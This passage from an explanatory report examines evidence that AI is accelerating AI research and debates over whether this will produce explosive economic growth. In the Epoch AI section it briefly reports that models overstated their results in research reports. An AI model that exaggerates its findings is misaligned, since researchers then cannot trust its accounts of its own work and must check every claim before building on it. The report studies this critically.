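In the last row, if one doubling takes a year, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4 months. In the first row, they take 17, 24 and 34 months, even though AI does a growing share of the research. Forethought, a research organisation, calls the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion and analyses it by weighing the same two opposing forces, positive feedback and diminishing returns.

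Based on METR's report, Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in capability seems to have provided a lot of extra labour. The second stage also looks stronger. A doubling of progress without faster growth in compute is evidence against some economists' view that a shortage of compute would cancel most of the benefit of extra labour. Compute could still become a bottleneck later, particularly if researchers can discover some algorithms only by training larger models.

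Davidson's update on the third stage is small and depends on the first. If AI labour did not cause the recent speed-up, ordinary research effort must have produced more progress than expected, so anyone who accepts that progress got faster has to raise their estimate of at least one stage. He concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but "still could go either way".

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's evidence on bottlenecks would help most here, but Anthropic redacted it. The finding does not rule out limits that appear only when AI does nearly all the research.

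Time may be one of those limits. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the time each loop takes rapidly approaches zero. If training and testing a new model always took at least two months, each generation could still be a bigger improvement than the last. Progress would then be faster than exponential, but it would not reach infinity by a fixed date.

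### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's experience is the clearest counterexample to Anthropic's. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that the company saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and although a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, Google attributed this to more computing power and investment in its organisation. AI already wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, so a company can hand most of its programming to AI without its models improving significantly faster. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

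The company's position has since become less clear. In late November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He used the term loosely, to mean AI helping to build later models. His remark is compatible with the October report if AI's contribution grew during the autumn, or if AI helped Google DeepMind maintain its pace rather than raise it. Neither account includes a figure for AI's share of the progress.

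OpenAI has published results for individual research tasks. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated how often its agents finished the tasks that staff gave them, without help:

| Type of task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person two to four hours, March 2026 | 23% |
| The same length of task, October 2026 | 46% |
| Monitoring training runs, October 2026 | 79% |
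| Writing code to serve models to users, October 2026 | 25% |

The success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months, but failures on the remaining tasks limit how much AI can speed up research as a whole. If agents removed 46 per cent of a researcher's work and did nothing for the rest, the researcher would finish about 1.9 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54). Working ten times as fast, as in Cotra's estimate, would require AI to save 90 per cent of the researcher's total working time.

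This comparison is only a rough guide. Agents can save time on tasks they don't finish, and they let researchers run experiments that nobody would otherwise have attempted. But staff probably delegate tasks that suit AI, so the success rate across all their work would be lower. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. OpenAI pays less than list price to run its own models, but spending on this scale suggests that it finds them very useful.

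### Tests of original research

Epoch AI tested a harder skill in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently discovered, which the models had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results provide little evidence about whether they could have invented it.

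In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had answered in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but those researchers rejected both results.

Both tests were small, the first covering one training method and the second two questions, and AI models are changing quickly. The results still fit METR's account of what AI can and can't do at Anthropic. An agent that turns a person's idea into a working experiment in an hour can speed up research a great deal without having good ideas of its own. The results are stronger evidence against full automation than against a speedup, because full automation would need AI to choose worthwhile questions and judge its own findings. Models that exaggerate their results would be a particular problem, because people would have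 to check every claim before building on it.

### Why productivity is hard to measure

The most direct way to test how much AI helps is to compare the same people working with and without it. METR has tried this with experienced software developers, randomly choosing which of their tasks they could use AI for. In its first study, from February to June 2025, developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI (95% interval 2 to 39 per cent longer). Yet they believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

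A larger experiment began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the ten developers who had also taken part in the first study now finished tasks in 18 per cent less time with AI, while new participants took 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the developers who relied most on AI had become reluctant to take part.

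Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks they had to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some developers ran several agents at once or worked on something else while they waited, so they could not say exactly how long a task had taken. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people who will work without it, so this kind of experiment becomes less informative.

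Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people judging accurately what they would have done without AI. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The two figures differ because people use AI for some work that is quick to do but not very valuable, such as making ten extra charts when they need only one of them.

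Anthropic had earlier relied partly on a staff survey to argue that risks from automated research were low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument, criticised the survey's small sample, wording and broad questions, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The same doubts apply to the Slack polls used to estimate a 12-fold speed-up. None of these studies measured productivity at a frontier company in late 2026, so they can't confirm or refute Cotra's estimate.

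### Narayanan's chain from delegation to explosion

Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a "normal technology", thinks people infer too much from how much work AI companies give to AI. In September 2026, he responded to an Anthropic chart of research automation by distinguishing six things that others often confuse, though each can happen without the next: delegating tasks, automating tasks, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion.

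Narayanan's main precedent is software engineering. Many teams now use AI to write nearly all their code, and they release software somewhat faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear how much users have benefited. He expects the same pattern in research. People can hand any task to AI if they understand it well enough to specify, but the work between tasks is hard to describe and still essential. Someone has to notice that a result looks wrong or that the original question no longer matters. Even if AI did every specified task, this remaining work would limit how fast research moves.

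He also points to a "production–progress paradox", in which individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if researchers use similar models and so pursue similar ideas. Because productivity is easy to see immediately and progress often becomes clear only in retrospect, a company may optimise for productivity instead of progress.

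METR's assessment, published about six weeks later, is evidence that at least one of these gaps has closed at Anthropic. If METR is right about the cause, automation there has sped up progress, at least on benchmarks. Narayanan could reply that benchmark scores are the kind of visible output he warns about. The later steps in his chain remain open. OpenAI, which has an incentive to advertise its progress, wrote in September that fully autonomous RSI "is not happening today".

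The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, thinks AI research is easier to automate than most work because researchers can measure its results. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) gives the example of pretraining loss on unseen text, which a computer can calculate within an experiment. Other possible tests include how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. He accepts that today's models are worse than people at almost everything, but expects narrow progress in AI research to produce generally better models, just as methods invented for translation later improved language models.

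Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects that the hardest parts of the job are choosing a good measure and creating the data to improve it. Patel replies that AI researchers already do much of the data work without being experts in other fields. In a study he funded, better data explained more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better model designs did, and most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating synthetic examples. His reply addresses Wu's point about data better than her point about measures. OpenAI's models became far more capable over almost three years while their pretraining loss hardly changed, so even the most convenient measure can miss most of the progress.

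### Naam's case for a weak loop

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI helps to improve AI but doubts that the feedback is strong enough to cause runaway growth. Naam estimates that it would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. On a simple reading, each improvement in AI therefore leads to a further improvement only 10 to 20 per cent as large. A 10 per cent gain would lead to another 1 to 2 per cent, then a fraction of that, and the later gains would together total only 11 to 25 per cent of the original one.

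Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that progress gets more difficult as the easy ideas run out, and that keeping up the current pace already takes exponentially more resources. Companies may therefore need better AI just to avoid slowing down. The same effect led Cotra to raise her estimate of AI's help to tenfold. She takes the faster progress as given and concludes that AI must be contributing an enormous amount of labour. Naam expects the growing difficulty of research to offset much of AI's contribution.

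In September, before METR published its findings, he argued, among other things, that AI progress showed no sign of runaway acceleration. Google DeepMind's steady index supports this argument. Anthropic's figures weaken it, but they do not refute his main claim, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress while companies keep adding chips and staff. Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster even if the loop never becomes self-sustaining.

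Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, also expects rapid progress without an explosion. In his newsletter article *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that AI will become central to building new models, but that adding more agents and computing power will bring more repetition and waste. He predicts that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. METR's estimate is hard to reconcile with a constant pace of progress at Anthropic since 2024, but a single increase in pace followed by steady progress would fit both the estimate and Lambert's prediction.

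The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's article on his blog, takes no side on whether an intelligence explosion is coming and notes that Naam's case rests on many assumptions. Naam says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Smith doubts that the debate over AI safety should depend so heavily on whether one happens. He considers AI already superhuman in many respects and expects it to surpass people in most or all respects soon, with or without an explosion.

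## Why many economists expect growth to rise slowly

The fourth premise, that AI's effects will reach the economy quickly, is the one economists dispute most. Many accept that models are improving extremely fast but expect only slightly faster economic growth for the next decade or two. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the disagreement largely to bottlenecks, the tasks that limit total output even when other tasks improve greatly. The best-known low estimate, however, comes from a simpler calculation that does not depend on bottlenecks.

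### Acemoglu's four numbers

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu published that estimate in "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" in 2024. He asked how much AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years. TFP is output per unit of labour and capital combined. He relied on Hulten's theorem, which holds that a small cost saving in one part of the economy raises national productivity by the saving multiplied by that part's share of GDP. The same arithmetic explains why steam added little to British productivity at first.

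MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the four numbers Acemoglu used. Tasks that AI could help with make up about 20 per cent of GDP, and using AI would be profitable in 23 per cent of them, so AI affects 4.6 per cent of GDP. It saves 27 per cent of the labour cost of those tasks, and labour is 53.5 per cent of their total cost, so the average saving is 14.4 per cent. The gain is therefore

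0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066,

or 0.66 per cent over the whole decade. GDP rises by more than TFP, because higher productivity also encourages investment. Acemoglu's estimate for GDP is 1.1 to 1.6 per cent over ten years, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* At the average American growth rate since 1947, about 3 per cent a year, the economy normally adds that much in four to six months.

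Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula and got a gain ten times as large.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks AI can help with | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
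| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | **about 10** |

Using the lowest and highest values they found plausible for each input, Aghion and Bunel got between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points of extra growth a year. The range is wide because the formula multiplies the inputs, though none of them varies by more than a factor of three.

Some of their choices are as debatable as Acemoglu's. Their 60 per cent comes from a study that rated the abilities each job needs, while two studies that rated individual tasks found 18.5 and 19.9 per cent. Their 40 per cent saving is the average of three experiments. Acemoglu had left out one of these, in which programmers finished a single task 56 per cent faster, because the task was so specific.

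Progress since 2024 has weakened the 23 per cent figure more than Acemoglu's other assumptions. It came from a study of computer vision, which estimated where AI was worth buying at the prices of the time, and Acemoglu kept it constant for ten years. The same study projected that the share would reach about 50 per cent in a decade if costs fell by 22 per cent a year, and about 80 per cent if they halved every year. Language models have become cheaper much faster than 22 per cent a year, even by Zhu's conservative index, which fell by about 40 per cent. Changing the share alone to 80 per cent in Acemoglu's formula raises the ten-year gain from 0.66 to 2.3 per cent, which is still less than a quarter of a percentage point a year.

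The 20 per cent figure also looks low for a whole decade. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) estimates that tasks making up 14 per cent of American labour costs already had significant AI use by late 2025. The 27 per cent saving has held up better. The paper's assumptions for mid-2026 imply a saving of 26 to 36 per cent on each task done with AI.

Even with updated inputs, the formula leaves out some effects, such as new products and faster research, so Aghion and Bunel also made a separate estimate from history. Annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe during the electricity boom of the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. A similar boost from AI would exceed their main task-based estimate, but they expect it to fade once the whole economy has adopted AI.

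### What unlimited output of one thing is worth

Hulten's theorem works well for small changes. For very large ones, the result depends on how well the cheap tasks can replace the expensive ones. Suppose the economy needs two equally important groups of tasks, say written work and work done in person, and total output is

Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/x₁ + 0.5/x₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of each. Both start at 1, and then AI increases x₁ while x₂ stays the same.

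| Written work (x₁) | Total output (Y) | Share of spending on written work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 0% |

The first doubling of written work raises output by a third. After a tenfold increase, another doubling adds less than 5 per cent. Even an unlimited amount of written work would only double the original output.

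How tight this limit is depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how far buyers shift towards something when it becomes relatively cheaper. The formula above has a σ of 0.5, so a 10 per cent fall in relative price raises the relative quantity by about 5 per cent. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the gain from unlimited output of some tasks for any σ below 1:

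gain = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where s is those tasks' share of spending beforehand. The table applies this to several cases. A gain of 1.5× means that output rises by half.

| Tasks with unlimited output | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 1.01× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| Cognitive work, a third of GDP | 1.19× | 1.5× | 3.4× |
| Half of GDP | 1.35× | 2× | 8× |
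| 95% of GDP | 3.6× | 20× | 8,000× |

Free and unlimited software would thus make the country about 2 per cent richer at a σ of 0.5. If σ reached 1, unlimited output of any one task would make total output unlimited too. The gains grow much faster as automation nears completion, because few bottlenecks remain.

These figures assume that the amount of other work stays fixed, so they are too low if displaced workers change jobs. In the two-group example, if everyone who did written work moved to in-person work and was equally good at it, x₂ would double and output would quadruple. But such moves are hard. Among unemployed people from cognitive occupations in the United States who found work between 2010 and 2019, only 19 per cent took a job outside those occupations.

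### Baumol's cost disease and weak links

The last column of the first table illustrates Baumol's cost disease. Performing a string quartet takes as many players and as much time as it did two centuries ago, but the players' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere or they will take other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people don't buy enough more of the cheaper goods to offset the lower prices, a growing share of their spending goes to the sectors whose productivity has improved least. The economy's growth then depends increasingly on those sectors.

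Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, calls the slow tasks "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will speed up substantially only when machines can do the vast majority of these weak-link tasks. Even so, Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes his view that AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era.

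Jones and Christopher Tonetti tested the idea on American history. They estimate that since 1950, machines' productivity at a given task has grown about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. Most growth came from moving more tasks to machines. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, at least 87 per cent of later TFP growth would not have happened.

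The estimate depends on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti themselves call heroic. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far businesses had automated them in each period. If the true rate of automation was half the rate ChatGPT gave, the lower bound on the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

They then simulated the future in a model where automation produces more ideas, and ideas allow more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry did, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. In that case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Weak links therefore delay an explosion in this model but may not prevent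 one. The faster case starts with growth of 4.2 per cent in 2020, about double the actual trend, so its dates are probably too early.

### Moll and Imas on double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) are more optimistic. They think the explosion in capabilities predicted by AI researchers is already happening. They still regard growth above 10 per cent as extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and consider 4 to 5 per cent a much more reasonable baseline. By contrast, Amodei has suggested that AI could push growth to 10 to 15 per cent a year.

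Moll and Imas advise people to consider how rich a country might become before working out the growth rate. An economy must grow by 4.7 per cent a year to double in 15 years, and by 16.6 per cent a year to become ten times as large. At the higher rate, it would be a hundred times as large after 30 years. A slow start raises the growth rate needed later. If growth stays at 2 per cent for the first five years, doubling within 15 requires about 6 per cent a year for the remaining ten.

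They accept that standard growth theory allows much faster growth, and that a textbook model can produce an explosion. In their view, five things would all have to happen:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI produces, rather than on scarce physical goods or services they want from a human being.
- Enough buyers exist for the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
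- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself advances explosively.

The five conditions are not independent, since AI that can automate research could probably automate much other work too. If each had a 70 per cent chance, the chance of all five would therefore be higher than the 17 per cent implied by independence. The last condition may not be necessary for a short burst of double-digit growth, because Korinek and colleagues' model produces one with almost no contribution from faster research.

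Moll has also bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033. The bet tests the most extreme predictions, but Moll would win it even if growth reached 12 per cent, which would refute his and Imas's baseline. That baseline is a bold forecast because it implies a far larger boost to growth than Acemoglu's estimate.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues wrote their paper for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to a company with an interest in how people see AI. The paper shows what a given amount of automation would do to the American economy by the start of 2030. It does not predict which of its three scenarios will happen or assign them probabilities.

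| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
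| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The first three rows are inputs and the rest are results. The TFP gain comes from a formula much like Acemoglu's. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 per cent of all tasks (0.5 × 0.6). Multiplying this by the gain on each task (0.80 in logarithms) and by labour's 60 per cent share of income gives about 14 per cent, close to the exact result of 13.4 per cent. GDP rises much more than TFP, mainly because companies build 56 per cent more capital than they would have without AI. Almost all the extra income goes to the owners of that capital.

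All three scenarios use a σ of 0.5, so even growth of 15 per cent is compatible with strong bottlenecks. Weak links limit how much the economy gains from automating a given set of tasks, but even a moderate gain means very fast growth if it arrives within a year or two. In the extreme scenario, the share of tasks done with AI rises from 1.4 per cent in mid-2026 to 30 per cent three and a half years later. Whether that is realistic depends mostly on how fast businesses adopt AI, and they have usually been slow to adopt new technologies.

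Research feedback adds little in this model. The stock of ideas is only 0.6 per cent higher by 2030 in the extreme scenario, because physical tasks hold research back and new ideas take decades to have their full effect. Korinek and colleagues say the true contribution is probably larger, since the model omits some of the ways research and automation speed each other up.

### How growth could become explosive

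Tom Davidson, whose analysis of Anthropic's research feedback appears above, made the case for much faster growth in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He argued that AI could restore the loop behind Roodman's curve, in which a larger economy produces more ideas and so grows faster. A company can add AI workers as fast as it can get chips and electricity, without waiting for the human population to grow.

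A simple model shows what has to happen. If machines can do every task, output depends only on capital, so Y = B·K, where K is the amount of capital and B is how much each unit produces. Suppose the economy invests 20 per cent of its output and 5 per cent of its capital wears out every year. Capital then grows at a rate of

0.20 × B − 0.05.

Under full automation, Jones and Tonetti's starting figures imply a machine productivity, B, of 0.4, which gives an ordinary growth rate of 3 per cent. If machines become twice as productive, growth rises to 11 per cent, and after another doubling it reaches 27 per cent. Full automation is therefore not enough for fast growth unless machines also keep improving. If they do, growth can rise without limit because no human bottleneck remains.

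Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) review this case in *Explosive growth from AI automation* and give three reasons why growth might become about ten times as fast. An AI workforce can expand along with the economy, which restores the increasing returns in Davidson's loop. It can also expand very quickly, and automating many tasks in a short period gives output a further temporary boost. They consider nine objections, including regulation, bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and conclude that none decisively rules out explosive growth. Explosive growth is therefore plausible if AI can replace workers broadly, but their review does not show that AI will soon be able to.

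Growth could accelerate before full automation. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that in its economic model, GATE, growth may exceed 20 per cent when AI has automated 30 per cent of useful tasks. Growth above 30 per cent requires AI to automate about 50 to 70 per cent of them. The first result is fairly close to Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, in which AI does 30 per cent of tasks and growth reaches 15 per cent.

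Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, doubts that such models are reliable so far outside historical experience. He notes in AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction* that ten years of 20 per cent growth would equal about 90 years of ordinary progress. Economists' simplifications might not matter at 2 per cent growth but could matter a great deal at 20. His objection applies equally to models that predict slow growth, if AI takes the economy into conditions they were not built for.

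### The assumptions that divide the two sides

Jones and Tonetti assume that σ, which measures how easily tasks replace one another, is 0.3, and Korinek and colleagues assume 0.5, but published estimates range from below 1 to above it. Unlimited cognitive work raises output by about a fifth if σ is 0.3 and more than triples output if σ is 0.75. All the estimates come from earlier technologies, so they may not apply to AI that lets people reorganise work altogether, for example by replacing a doctor's appointment with continuous monitoring at home.

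Korinek and colleagues exclude rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why their analysis stops at 2030. Cognitive occupations employ 62 per cent of American workers, so without robots the work done by the other 38 per cent remains a bottleneck. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects robots to match typical human workers at general labour around the end of the decade, and growth to reach at least 30 per cent by 2040. Once robots can do that work, the remaining bottlenecks would be things like energy, so σ would no longer measure how much human labour holds the economy back.

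This forecast rests partly on extending METR's time-horizon trend from software to physical work. That is a large leap, since METR found much shorter horizons even when models only had to operate a computer by looking at its screen. Jones and Tonetti's historical data, however, end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from today's AI.

**The supply of capital.** Automation needs chips, power stations and machines, and their prices may rise if demand surges. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1 per cent rise in the return on capital increases its supply by 3 per cent. If supply rose by only 1 per cent, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario would shrink from 32 to 21 per cent, and average wages would be 9 per cent lower than without AI instead of 10 per cent higher. With unlimited capital at today's return, the GDP gain would be 43 per cent. Capital supply therefore matters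 more for wages than for whether growth is fast.

**How GDP counts cheap goods.** In the two-group example, a tenfold increase in written work raises output from 1 to 1.82 when statisticians keep updating prices, as they do in modern national accounts. At the original prices, output would appear to rise to 5.5 (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1). Both figures are valid, but the lower one reflects how little people value an extra document once documents are nearly free.

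GDP can also miss real benefits. If a woman uses a free chatbot to write a will instead of paying a lawyer $800, recorded spending falls even if the will is just as good. Moll and Imas mention such measurement problems as a reason GDP may understate AI's benefits. Someone who expects AI to transform daily life and someone who expects 4 per cent growth could therefore both be right.

### Growth and productivity by late 2026

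AI's effect on productivity was probably still too small to see in national statistics. Korinek and colleagues estimate that 1.4 per cent of work was done with AI in mid-2026. The formula combines this share with their figures for the gain on each task to give a total rise in TFP of 0.25 to 0.4 per cent since 2024, or less than 0.2 percentage points a year. American productivity growth often changes by a percentage point or more from one year to the next for unrelated reasons.

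Evidence from companies and the labour market also shows little effect from AI so far. In a 2025 McKinsey survey cited by Baily and colleagues, more than 80 per cent of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. Korinek and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that AI's effects on the labour market had been "relatively muted", although its use had grown rapidly.

GDP is a poor guide to AI's effect on productivity for now because of the boom in AI investment. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the AI inside it proves useful, although spending on imported chips does not. A rise in growth during 2026 would therefore not show that AI had made other businesses more productive.

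These data fit both slow growth and the early stage of a rapid change. The three scenarios start from the same conditions in mid-2026, and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027. By the start of 2030, TFP would be growing by 7.3 per cent a year in the extreme scenario and 2.3 per cent in the substantial one. In the modest scenario it would be growing by 1.2 per cent, which would still be hard to distinguish from the 1.0 per cent expected without AI.

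## Why use may lag far behind invention

Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios differ mainly in how fast businesses take up AI. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor argue that this will take decades, however quickly the models improve. They made the case in "AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which they consider transformative. Their argument has four premises:

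1. New methods, new products, early adoption and the reorganisation of work are separate stages, each with its own speed limit.
2. Progress through the stages is slowest where mistakes are dangerous.
3. Benchmarks measure methods, so rising scores say little about usefulness.
4. Benefits and harms come from using AI, not from developing it.

They conclude that the large effects will unfold over decades, even if progress in methods could be "arbitrarily sped up".

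### Four stages and the electric factory

Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, gives each stage an example from software, a way to measure it and some limits on its speed:

| Stage | Example | Measure | Speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products | AI code editor | Trials with real users | Unreliability, the last details of a working product |
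| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Software made for each person or team | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and customs |

Adaptation is the slowest. If AI could write reliable software cheaply, a company might have its own program made instead of buying the one everyone else uses. That would change which software companies exist and whom they employ. Narayanan calls this example speculation and thinks adaptation has barely begun, even in programming.

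The main precedent is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, the machines had to stand where belts from the central engine could reach them. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the steam engine, left everything else alone and gained little. The large gains came later, when they put power wherever they wanted it and rearranged the building around the production line. They also had to hire, train and supervise workers differently. Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, and the economic historian Paul David found that the productivity gains took nearly 40 years to appear in the statistics.

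Some of those 40 years were spent building power stations and lines. AI largely avoids that delay because people already have computers and the internet, so the better comparison is the years owners spent working out how to run an electric factory.

Slow adoption also slows product improvement. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars collected better data, but developers could not put thousands of unproven cars on the road, so the process took two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many industries to need a similar loop, because much of what a company knows about its work is not written down.

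### The sepsis tool

Their example of a safety-critical use is a hospital tool from Epic, a company that makes medical-record software. It warned doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and did well in Epic's own tests. Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked it against the records of 38,455 patients at their hospital. Mind Matters (2021) reports the results:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
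|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |

The tool missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. It classified 80 per cent of patients correctly, but a tool that never raised an alert would have classified 93 per cent correctly.

Narayanan and Kapoor blame one of the model's inputs, which recorded whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In old records this predicts sepsis very well, but a warning is little use once the doctor has started treatment. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, Epic objected that the study's researchers had not adjusted the model to their own patients and had defined sepsis differently.

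At another health system, the tool gave about 30 false alarms for every true one. Bjarnason's *AI in healthcare* reports that the tool became useful only after the hospital sent its alerts to a dedicated team, which decided when to warn other staff. Most of that gain came from reorganising work, as in the factories. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, staff at Duke University's emergency department also had to create new routines around a different sepsis tool, which they piloted for two and a half years.

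Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or the mistreatment of children. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. This is good evidence that institutions buying specialised software are cautious, but the list predates the wide use of chatbots.

### Scores and reliability

GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the American bar exam, but lawyers' daily work differs from answering exam questions. The tasks whose automation would change the profession most, such as preparing a legal filing, are hard to score because good lawyers disagree about strategy.

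Narayanan's research group has since measured a more specific gap, between the accuracy of AI models and their reliability. If an AI agent always succeeds on the same 70 per cent of tasks, a company can hand those over and keep the rest, but if it fails at random 30 per cent of the time, somebody has to check all its work. Most benchmarks give both agents the same score. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan reported that the accuracy of leading companies' models had risen sharply over about two years, while their reliability had risen by only five to ten percentage points.

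This explains some of the slow uptake without assuming that people are timid or set in their ways. It also makes the forecast of a decades-long lag less secure, because reliability depends partly on the model, and AI companies could improve it much faster than hospitals or courts can reorganise.

### Programmers as an early test

Programmers took up AI sooner than people in most other professions, and they leave detailed records of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

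| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that people still have to review the changes and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, which implies a tighter bottleneck than Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy.

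In the keynote, Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code is perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, delivering and maintaining it. If AI did the coding instantly and engineers spent the saved time on the rest, they would finish 1.5 times as much. By this rough estimate, a 1.3-fold rise in releases is over halfway to the limit.

Getting people to use the new software is a further obstacle. Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps have appeared on major online marketplaces since mid-2025, but found no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. Their data exclude software that companies write for themselves, and the newest tools had been available for only about a year. The results are strong evidence of a lag, but it is not clear from them whether it will last years or decades.

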